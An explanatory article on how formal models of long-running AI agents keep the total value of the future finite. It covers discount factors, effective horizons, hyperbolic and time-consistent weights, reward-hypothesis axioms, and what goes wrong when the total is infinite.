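# Finite or unbounded: the total value of the future in models of long-running AI agents

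## What it means for the future to have a finite value

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly acts, observes the result and chooses its acts to bring about what it values. The agent runs for a fixed number of steps in some formal models, but in many others it runs forever, which suits questions about its long-run behavior. An agent that runs forever has to compare whole futures, and the value of an endless future is a sum of infinitely many terms, which may not add up to any number. Nearly all models avoid this problem with the assumption that the future's total value is finite.

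### The agent and its total

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number measuring how much value that step contributes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are moving its motors and sending data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a set goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

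The obvious way to score a future is to add up its rewards. If the robot runs forever, that sum "may diverge", as Leike puts it: it can grow past every number. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number below 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The total value of a future is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. Since the environment may be partly random, and the agent may be unsure how it works, one policy can lead to many different histories. The value of the policy is its expected total: the total of each history times the probability of that history, summed over all of them. A policy with a 90% chance of a total of 100 and a 10% chance of nothing has a value of 90. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value.

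Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The best possible future gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … Everything after the first term is the same series multiplied by γ, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). (This step is valid because the first n terms add up to (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and γⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows.) No policy can exceed this total, even if it collects rewards forever. The maximum is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

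This set-up is still the norm. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that learns to predict its own future rewards without building a model of the world, and proves that in the long run the agent comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance. The paper uses rewards between 0 and 1 and, in its main analysis, a constant γ. It multiplies the total by 1 − γ so that the total also lies between 0 and 1. Without that multiplication the range is 0 to 1/(1 − γ), as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes for a similar model. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the totals, because it multiplies them all by the same positive number.

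The ceiling requires bounded rewards and summable weights, meaning weights on future steps that add up to a finite number. Leike explains that these two assumptions, together with finite sets of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation plus its reward), guarantee that the sums are finite and that a best policy exists. Limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 is only a minor further restriction, because one can shift and stretch any bounded rewards into that range without changing which policy is best. If rewards are unbounded, Leike warns, the discounted sum might diverge, and it may no longer be clear what the best action is.

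A discounted sum is one way to score a history. More generally, a utility function gives each complete history a number, and the agent maximises expected utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses such general utility functions in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that weighs up all computable hypotheses about its environment. The functions need not involve rewards, but the paper requires them to be continuous, which means roughly that events late enough in a history can change its utility only by a tiny amount. If there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, any continuous function of histories has a maximum, so expected utility has a ceiling even without a discount factor.

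### Five claims about an infinite future

An "infinite future" can mean at least five things, which are easy to confuse. A model can satisfy some of them without satisfying the rest.

1. Time never ends. An agent with γ = 0.99 that receives a reward of 1 at every step has an endless future, and that future is worth 100.
2. Reward per step has no ceiling. Let the reward be 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 3 at the third and so on. At γ = 0.99 the total is 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000.
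3. One outcome has infinite total value. Take away the discounting, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, although no single step is worth more than 1.
4. The utility function is unbounded. Suppose a machine always breaks down sooner or later, and the utility of its history is the number of steps it ran. Every history has a finite utility, but there is no highest one.
5. The expected total is infinite or undefined. Toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and pay out 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes n tosses. The chance of n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds exactly 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If the payout is a loss whenever n is odd, the contributions run −1, +1, −1, +1, and the running sum switches between −1 and 0 without settling on a number.

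The standard model, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ below 1, accepts endless time and rejects the other four.

Utility can be unbounded even if every outcome has a finite value, though unbounded utility is easily confused with infinite value. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, distinguishes them by whether the outcome can depend on the probability. Utility is unbounded if, for every probability above zero, there is some outcome good enough that this chance of it outweighs a sure gain of one unit. For infinite utility, a single outcome must outweigh the sure unit at every probability above zero. One of Goodsell's examples is the ethical view that the value of a world is the total welfare of the people in it. If a happy life counts for 1, and there could be any finite number of happy people, then utility is unbounded although each of these worlds has a finite value. The same holds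 if value grows only with the square root of the number of happy lives.

Expected utility can also be well defined when utility is unbounded. Goodsell points out that if every option has only finitely many possible outcomes, every option has a well-defined expected utility, however large the individual outcomes are. An expected value can be finite even with infinitely many possible outcomes. If the machine in the fourth example has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, its expected lifespan is 100 steps, though it has no maximum lifespan. The coin game (known as the St Petersburg gamble) has an infinite expected value because its prizes double as fast as their probabilities halve.

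*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) explains why the coin game is strange. The player is certain to win a finite amount, yet someone who values money in strict proportion to its quantity has to rate a ticket above every finite sum. Russell and Isaacs don't think infinite value in itself causes the problem. In one of their examples, a person can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home, and she regards the aquarium trip as infinitely better than the park trip. She takes whichever gamble gives the better chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break a tie. No real-valued utility function can represent her preferences, but they are perfectly orderly and cause no problems for her choices.

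### Growth against discounting

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on still had a finite total, because growth by a fixed amount per step always loses in the end to a constant discount factor. Growth by a fixed percentage can win. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and multiplies by μ at each step. The discounted reward then multiplies by γμ at each step, and the total is

1 + γμ + (γμ)² + … = 1/(1 − γμ)

as long as γμ is below 1. If γμ is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum is infinite. With growth of 2% a step, so that μ = 1.02, the results are as follows.

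| γ | γμ | Total without growth | Total with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.9894 | about 33 | about 94 |
| 0.98 | 0.9996 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.99 | 1.0098 | 100 | infinite |

The total is finite only when γ is below 1/1.02, which is a little above 0.98. Just below that threshold, the total is enormous and very sensitive to small changes in γ or the growth factor of 1.02. Above it, the sum grows without limit, though it may look small at first. At γ = 0.99, it is only about 169 after 100 steps but about 1.75 million after 1,000.

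*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses a condition on growth to defend its assumption that each step is worth between 0 and 1. If the value available at step t stays below μᵗ, and γμ is below 1, one can account for the growth by replacing the discount factor γ with γμ. For example, an agent with γ = 0.97 and 2% growth per step makes the same choices as an agent with γ = 0.9894 whose rewards have a fixed ceiling. The assumption therefore also covers some cases where the available value grows. If γμ is 1 or more, this replacement fails and future value is generally infinite, a case the paper excludes "to avoid foundational problems".

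In economics, too, whether a total is finite depends on how growth compares with discounting. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, study decision-makers whose discount factor changes from one period to the next and may sometimes exceed 1. Their condition requires only that the expected product of the factors be below 1 over some fixed number of periods, from any starting point. For example, if the factor is 1.02 or 0.97 with equal probability, independently each period, its average is 0.995, and a reward of 1 per period has an expected total of 200. They find that in many cases the problem isn't well defined unless this condition holds. They also adapt the condition to unbounded rewards, where lifetime value is finite only if discounting outweighs the growth of the rewards.

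### Why the 2020 paper calls the assumption foundational

Tětek and colleagues were studying agents that can rewrite their own policies, and they show that in an agent which chooses slightly imperfectly, self-modification can make the damage grow exponentially. What matters here is the list of ten assumptions that they set out before the proofs. Three concern the value of the future directly: the limit on value per step, the use of discounting, and the choice of a constant discount factor. A fourth lets time run on without end. The other six are:

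- errors of a fixed maximum size;
- an unlimited ability to self-modify;
- no reward or penalty for self-modification as such;
- no mechanism by which humans could correct the agent;
- a focus on the worst case;
- a "dualistic" agent, which stands apart from its environment and affects it only through its actions.

They then sort their choices on a scale from technical to foundational. The model of errors is a technical choice. Constant discounting and endless time are in the middle, as parts of the problem that one could vary to get more optimistic results. They put only the dualistic agent and the finite value of the future at the foundational end. They write that both are standard in the field, but that dropping them might open up "important and fruitful model classes" for things that existing theory does not yet capture.

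It makes sense to put discounting and finite value in different categories, even though discounting is there largely to keep the value finite. The total can stay finite without discounting if the model ends after a fixed number of steps, and the paper recommends studying that case. Giving up finite value is a bigger step, since the agent would then need a new way to rank futures.

The paper assumes discounting but doesn't insist on it. The possible reasons it lists are limits on computation, growing uncertainty about later events, and the wish to avoid comparing infinite values. It also acknowledges that discounting fits poorly with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally, and that other ways of adding up future value would generally suit long-term goals better. It doesn't use these methods because they are poorly developed. This seems a fair account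 of why the assumption is there, but it gives little reason to expect that dropping it would help. The paper builds no model with an infinite total, so its remark about fruitful new models is a suggestion for research.

The choice still has important effects, including on whether the agent's problem has a solution. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can collect a reward only once, and gets 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best policy, even though the total can never exceed 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent should collect at step 10 or step 11, which tie exactly. A finite total is therefore not enough to guarantee a best policy; the weight on late events also has to shrink. But this shrinking weight can hide outcomes that people care about. At γ = 0.99, everything from step 1,000 onwards is worth at most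 about 0.004 as seen from the first step, but an agent that has reached step 1,000 again has a future worth up to 100. An agent could ruin that whole future and lose almost nothing as valued from the first step. Tětek and colleagues observe that this is no concern for someone who cares only about discounted value, but a serious one for designers who added the discount factor for convenience and wanted the agent to do well over the long term.

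## Discount weights and how far ahead they look

An agent with γ = 0.99 has almost no reason, at the start, to care about anything after step 1,000, because its weights shrink by 1% at every step. Many other sequences of weights also add up to a finite number. Some shrink much more slowly, and agents that use them plan much further ahead.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares discount weights by their effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that contain half of the remaining weight. With a constant discount factor γ, moving h steps ahead multiplies the remaining weight by γʰ, so the effective horizon is the h at which γʰ = ½, or ln 2/ln(1/γ). This is about 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

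Other authors use the same name for different quantities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Leike uses it for the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1%, the number is 459 at γ = 0.99. So an agent with a half-weight horizon of 69 steps still gives some weight to step 200.

### Ways to keep the total finite

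The table lists the main discount weights and an agent's half-weight horizon under each at steps 100 and 1,000. The fixed lifetime is 10,000 steps, and K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k.

| Device | Weight on step k | Sum of the weights | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m | (m − k + 1)/2 | about 4,950 | about 4,500 |
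| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95^(k−1) | 20 | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^(k−1) | 100 | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1 | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power 1.5 | 1/k^1.5 | about 2.6 | about 3k | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic, from k = 2 | 1/(k(ln k)²) | about 2.1 | about k² | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | at most 1 | outgrows every computable function | – | – |
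| Reward-summable environment | 1 | infinite, but total reward is at most 1 | depends on the environment | – | – |

A fixed lifetime is the simplest way to keep the total value finite. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that it suits tasks with a known end and, without discounting, avoids the usual bias towards early rewards. But designers often don't know the lifetime. Hutter observes that how long people let a system run may depend on how well it performs.

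Geometric weights need no end date, but γ sets a fixed time scale. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 69 steps, whether the agent is new or has run for a million steps. Under power weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. For weights of 1/k^(1+ε), the horizon at age k is about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k steps, which is k at ε = 1 and 1,023k at ε = 0.1. Hutter recommends the quadratic version (ε = 1), partly because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance. It also seems to roughly match how people plan, since Hutter suggests that people aged k years seldom plan more than k years ahead.

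The harmonic weights 1/k add up to infinity. Dividing them by (ln k)² gives near-harmonic weights, which shrink only slightly faster but have a finite sum.

Hutter's universal discount reaches further still, because it gives a large weight to any step whose number has a short description, however late the step comes. A very short program can print 10^100 (a 1 and a hundred zeros), so step 10^100 gets more weight than most steps with fifty-digit numbers, few of which have a description much shorter than their digits. But no program can compute K(k) for every k, so an agent could only approximate these weights.

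Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, use no discount weights. They wanted to score an agent's intelligence with a single number, with no adjustable parameter such as γ. Geometric discounting, they note, keeps the total finite and settles how much early rewards count relative to late ones. They do both by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. A reward at step one million then counts as much as the same reward at step 1, and any reason to collect reward early has to come from the environment. This restriction is severe because their environments have finitely many reward levels. If the smallest positive reward is 0.01, for example, an agent that runs forever can be rewarded on at most 100 steps.

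Legg and Hutter consider the objection that such a limit is natural for a game like chess but odd to demand of a universe. They reply that a universe contains no rewards, because reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. Strictly, reward belongs to a separate goal system, which can satisfy the limit. This is a fair answer, but it makes the finite total an assumption about goals. The goal of keeping the lights on every day, forever, meets that assumption only if later days count for less, which reintroduces discounting.

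The limit also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Waiting another step can always be better, as with the one-time reward of 1 − 1/t, for instance if each wait raises the chance of getting the reward. This is a problem for a definition of the ideal agent, though not for a test that scores given agents.

### Hyperbolic weights

Psychologists and economists often describe human impatience with hyperbolic weights, which give a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt). A larger κ means more impatience. These weights are not summable. At κ = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows very slowly, to about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million. It still grows without bound, because the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. The sum is also infinite for other values of κ, because for t ≥ 1 the weight is always at least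 1/(1 + κ) times 1/t. Since an infinite sum has no half, plain hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon either.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, replace these weights with 1/(1 + κt)^β, where β is greater than 1. If β is only slightly above 1, the agent behaves much as before, but the weights have a finite sum, about 10.6 at κ = 1 and β = 1.1. They also allow the original weights in environments where rewards dwindle so that the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero. Without such a condition, they warn, there may be no policy that comes close to the best.

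At κ = 1, hyperbolic weights are an equal mixture of all the geometric ones, since the integral of γᵗ over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t). This gives another way to see why the plain sum is infinite, because the mixture includes values of γ as close to 1 as one likes, with totals as large as one likes. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build a game-playing agent that learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them. The list of factors is finite and the largest is below 1, so that factor dominates in the distant future. The agent's weights therefore approximate hyperbolic ones for a while, but their sum is finite.

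### Time consistency

Even when their sum is finite, hyperbolic weights can also make an agent abandon its plan without learning anything new. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 once the 30 days have passed. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 per day reproduce this. In advance, the $110 has a discounted value of 110/32 = 3.44, and the $100 has a value of 100/31 = 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $110 has a value of 110/2 = 55, and the agent takes the $100 instead.

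Lattimore and Hutter call discount weights time consistent if, in every possible environment, a plan that is best by the agent's earlier weights is still best by its later ones. They prove that this holds exactly when the weights used at each later step are proportional, over all remaining steps, to the weights used at the first step.

Proportional weights are enough to prevent reversals, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. They are also necessary, because if the ratio of two weights changes, the agent will reverse its choice between some pairs of rewards. In the example, the weights on days 30 and 31 are in the ratio 32 to 31 on day 0 and 2 to 1 on day 30, so the agent will change its mind about any later prize that is between about 3.2% and 100% larger than the earlier one.

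It follows that geometric weights are the only consistent ones that depend on delay alone, a result the economist Robert Strotz first obtained in 1955. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. At step 1 the agent gives step t the weight w(t − 1), and at step 2 it gives the same step the weight w(t − 2). If the weights are consistent, there is a positive number α such that, for every t from 2 onwards,

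w(t − 2) = α · w(t − 1).

If n = t − 2 and γ = 1/α, then w(n + 1) = γ · w(n) for every n, so w(n) = γⁿ · w(0). The sum is finite only if γ is below 1.

This result does not rule out weights tied to calendar time. If step 500 has a weight of 1/(500 × 501) whether the agent looks at it from step 1 or from step 499, the weights in use at different times are identical, and therefore proportional. Such an agent can still grow more patient. Offered a reward of 1 at step k or 1.1 at step k + 1, an agent with quadratic weights takes the earlier reward if k is below 20 and the later one if k is above 20. But it ranks the two rewards in each offer the same way at every age, so it never breaks a plan. The drawback is that every decision depends on the agent's age, so it may act differently in two situations that are otherwise the same.

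Inconsistent weights can make an agent put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, where the reward is a little larger, so it never collects anything. An agent that understands its own inconsistency can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. This game has two stable solutions, collecting on odd steps or collecting on even steps, worth 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, but the weights don't determine which one the successive selves will follow. Tiny inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ, do little damage because the loss is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights from step to step.

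Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced this kind of procrastination in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment and could take a reward of 4 at any step or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. With geometric weights, it always followed its plans. At γ of 0.4 or less it took the small reward every time and collected 792 over 200 steps, and at 0.6 or more it followed the longer path and collected 33,000. At one setting of the hyperbolic weights, it planned at every step to take the 4 now and start on the path to the 1,000 immediately afterwards, so it took the 4 all 200 times.

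A larger experiment suggests that consistency matters for learning agents too. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, compared two agents with hyperbolic weights on 50 Atari video games. One restarted the weights at every step, like the agent of Fedus and colleagues, while the other, consistent agent kept them fixed from the start of the game. The consistent agent did better in 39 of the games, with a median gain of 18%. It kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that was also given the elapsed time, so the extra information doesn't explain the result. The scores for individual games are imprecise because each game had only three runs. Both agents used hyperbolic weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether hyperbolic discounting is better than geometric.

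### Which preferences fit a discounted sum

So far the agent's goal has been a weighted sum by assumption. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a preference must be like for such a sum to express it. They start from a ranking of gambles over finite histories and impose five axioms. Four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

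- completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order;
- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four yield a utility function u, but not yet a sum of rewards. One could call every increase in utility a "reward", but its size might depend on the agent's whole past. The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, removes that dependence. Put the same event e in front of two gambles A and B, and the strength of the preference between them changes by a factor γ(e), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on e:

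u(eA) − u(eB) = γ(e) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Rearranging gives u(eA) − γ(e)u(A) = u(eB) − γ(e)u(B). The left side doesn't involve B and the right side doesn't involve A, so both must equal some number that depends on e alone. Call it r(e), the reward for the event. Then u(eA) = r(e) + γ(e)u(A), and applying this again and again to a longer history gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

The conclusion depends mostly on the fifth axiom, which comes close to assuming it by having one common factor scale every later preference. The axiom is more useful for identifying goals that don't fit. Lattimore and Hutter mention a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes having the same dish twice in a row. This diner would choose pizza for a first meal but pasta after a pizza. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference, so the diner breaks the axiom. The usual fix is to include the previous meal in what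 the agent observes, so that the reward for pizza can depend on it.

The classic axioms also exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that rewards can't express a goal with values that are incomparable or incommensurable. In Russell and Isaacs' example, a person prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. This preference breaks continuity, because no mixture of the aquarium and staying home is exactly as good as the park. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a hard constraint, such as maximising one total while keeping the expected value of another at or above zero, can break both independence and continuity.

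The axioms don't make the total value of the future finite, because they allow γ(e) to equal 1 for every event, which means no discounting. Each finite history still has a finite total, and Bowling and colleagues rank one endless policy at least as high as another if, from some step on, its expected total is always at least as high. They also prove that if γ(e) may be any non-negative number, even one above 1, the fifth axiom amounts to the simpler requirement that adding the same opening event never changes which of two gambles is better. The ceiling of 1 is therefore an extra assumption. A finite total requires the further assumption that the discounting is strong enough to overcome the rewards.

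### Summable weights in recent work

Summable weights are still the default. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph from October 2026, concentrates on problems with γ below 1 and problems with a fixed number of steps, both of which have a finite total. Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI pursue much more general utilities, but they start from a standard value function whose weights have a finite sum.

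Researchers discount future rewards in large part for convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists long-run average reward among the alternatives, but explains that a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total finite and makes the standard algorithms converge. These algorithms start with a guess at the value of each situation, then repeatedly replace it with the immediate reward plus γ times the guess for the next situation. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 that error at least halves every 69 rounds.

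Even when the weights have a finite sum, errors may not keep shrinking by a fixed percentage. With power or hyperbolic weights they eventually stop doing so, because the ratio of each weight to the one before it approaches 1. For endless problems, Moghimi and colleagues therefore assume a finite sum and also cap that ratio below 1, so an agent with hyperbolic preferences ends up with geometric ones. Kim and Lee extend their proofs beyond constant γ, but only to consistent weights that shrink faster than some geometric sequence. This keeps the effective horizon below a fixed limit and excludes the quadratic weights that Hutter had recommended twenty years earlier.

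### A task too long for every fixed horizon

Hutter objects to geometric weights because every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe, as Hutter notes, but not for chess.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 per step, and can give this up at any time to start a project that gives no reward for n steps and then 1 per step forever. With geometric weights, the project is worth starting only if γⁿ is above 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the agent will accept a project of up to 229 steps but will always turn down one of 230, even though its reward per step would be ten times higher once the project was finished. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves the limit to 2,301 steps, and Moghimi and colleagues note that values close to 1 make learning slow and unstable. Raising γ gradually as the agent ages doesn't work either, because the weights it uses at different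 times are then no longer proportional, and the agent will abandon plans it made earlier.

Quadratic weights also have a finite sum, but they set no such limit. An agent that uses them keeps its steady income at first and starts the 230-step project at step 106. In general, it starts a project once its age reaches about 46% of the project's length, so no project is too long if the offer stays open. But the agent is very short-sighted when young. It would put off a million-step project until about step 460,000, and would never take it up if the offer lapsed after the first thousand steps.

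## What fails when the total is infinite

With any fixed γ, some projects take too long to be worth starting. An agent that gives every step the same weight has no such horizon, but its totals can be infinite. Keeping an income of 0.1 per step forever and giving it up for a project that later earns 1 per step forever both add up to infinity. The total therefore gives the agent no reason to start the project, even if it takes only one step.

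### Ties at infinity

Such ties are very common. If rewards are never negative, a policy that earns 1 at every step, one that earns 2 at every step, and one that earns 1 every millionth step all have the same infinite total. So does a policy that earns nothing for its first billion steps and then earns 1 at every step.

Probabilities also stop mattering when the total is infinite. If one policy has a 99% chance of leading to an endless stream of rewards and another has a 1% chance, both have an infinite expected total, because 1% of infinity is still infinity. An agent that compares expected totals is indifferent between them. If rewards can also be negative, some policies have no expected total. For example, an even chance of gaining or losing 1 per step forever would be worth infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Long-run averages, or step-by-step comparisons of two running totals,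 can break many of the ties between infinite totals.

### Averages that never settle

If rewards are never negative, the running total can't fall, so it either approaches a finite limit or grows without bound. Dividing the total by the number of steps gives an average that stays between 0 and 1 when the rewards do, but this average may never converge. Hutter gives the example of a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The table compares a policy that earns these rewards with one that earns 0.5 at every step.

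| Steps so far | Total from doubling runs | Average | Total at 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 7.5 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.68 | 15.5 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.33 | 31.5 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.67 | 63.5 |

The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The policy with the larger total changes with every run, and the gap between the totals roughly doubles each time. Which policy is ahead depends on when one stops counting, and an endless future has no final step at which to compare them.

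The doubling is essential because it makes each run about as long as everything before it. If each run is only one step longer than the last (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s), a single run eventually makes up a negligible share of the history, and the average settles at 1/2.

Discounted values can swing as well. In the sequence with slowly growing runs, an agent with γ = 0.99 eventually meets runs of 10,000 steps, far longer than its horizon. Its discounted value is almost 100 at the start of such a run of 1s and almost 0 at the start of the next run of 0s. Hutter shows that the discounted value doesn't converge when measured from later and later steps, although the average does. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single number for the agent's long-run performance, but it doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because the discounted value at any given step is finite.

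### Endless postponement

A finite total doesn't guarantee a best policy either. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and it receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Without discounting, waiting another step always increases the reward, so an agent that always takes the better option never collects it.

Discounting makes it stop at a definite step. Collecting at step t + 1 instead of step t multiplies the reward by t²/(t² − 1) and the weight by γ. Waiting is therefore worthwhile exactly when γt² is greater than t² − 1, which means

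t < 1/√(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is exactly 10, so steps 10 and 11 tie. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is about 31.6, and the agent collects at step 32. At γ = 0.9999 it collects at step 100 or 101. The discounted value of the best choice rises from 0.82 to 0.94 to 0.98 and approaches 1 as γ does. But the agent also collects later and later, and the limiting policy is to wait forever, which is worth 0.

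Hutter used the same reward in 2006 to show that a long fixed lifetime causes the same problem. An agent that lives for m steps should collect at step m, so it waits longer as m grows. Unlike the procrastinating agent, whose inconsistent weights made it keep dropping its plan to collect, the undiscounted agent has consistent preferences over time but no best plan.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a related case under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent gets a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday, and working s days in a row earns it s² days of holiday. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. If it will live for 1,001,000 days, it should work for 1,000 days and then rest for a million. Splitting the work up is worse, since repeating two days of work and four days off gives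 a reward on only two-thirds of days. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday starts. With an infinite lifetime, an agent following this pattern works forever and gets no reward. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably do the same once it had learned the rule.

In this case, though, good policies for an infinite lifetime do exist. The agent could work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. Its share of days off is 87.5% after 10 rounds and 98.5% after 100, and approaches 100%. The mistake is to assume that the plan approached by the best plans for longer and longer finite lifetimes must be best for an infinite one. Hutter notes that rewards in this example can depend on events in the very distant past, and conjectures that planning for an infinite lifetime works in better-behaved environments.

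### Wine, Purgatory and Satan's apple

Philosophers have studied the same problem with other examples. In a 1983 puzzle quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), John Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asks when to drink it. Any date is too early, but someone who waits forever never drinks the wine.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider a person whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a long life has a ceiling, they can advise the person to pick a large number of years, which will come close to the ceiling. The one-off reward is similar, since collecting it at step 100 secures 0.99 of a possible 1. But if every extra year adds the same amount of utility, no choice is even close to the best. They think the question of what to choose then has no answer, although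 a longer life is still better than a shorter one.

In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven, and he gets the same offer after each day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so if he stops after n days in Hell, he ends up n days ahead. But he accepts every offer, so he stays in Hell forever. No policy here is close to optimal, which Lattimore and Hutter warn can happen when the weights aren't summable and the rewards don't dwindle. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the man also reasons badly, because he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

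Their harder case, Satan's apple, doesn't depend on that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take any number of them, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever else she takes, any given piece makes her better off, because she gets more apple and a single piece never changes whether she has to leave. So she seems to have a conclusive reason to take each piece, yet taking them all is worse than taking none.

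This couldn't happen with finitely many options. Some selection would be best, and it would have to include every piece that is worth taking regardless of the rest. Eve has no best selection, so the argument fails, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she isn't rationally required to take every piece if she makes all her choices at once. If she decides piece by piece, the outcome may depend on whether she can bind herself to a plan. Merely intending to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece will again look worth taking. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, they accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she will then lose her place in the Garden. They attribute this loss to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality.

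Other philosophers dispute that defence, which relies on the principle that a decision rule isn't at fault if the only agents it leads to disaster are those who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, observe that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often treat such vulnerability as proof of irrational preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if no proposed solution works.

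In the formal models of agents, binding needs no extra mechanism, because a policy fixes the action for every possible history from the start. The agent can avoid Eve's disaster by choosing a policy that stops after a million pieces. But it still has no best policy, because stopping one piece later would always be better.

### Continuity and the existence of a best policy

In all such cases, a series of choices gets better and better, but the choice it approaches is much worse. Bartha and colleagues call this "discontinuity at infinity". Wyeth and Hutter exclude it by requiring a continuous utility function. Utility is continuous if, for any endless history, the range of utilities among all histories that share its first n steps shrinks to the utility of that history as n grows.

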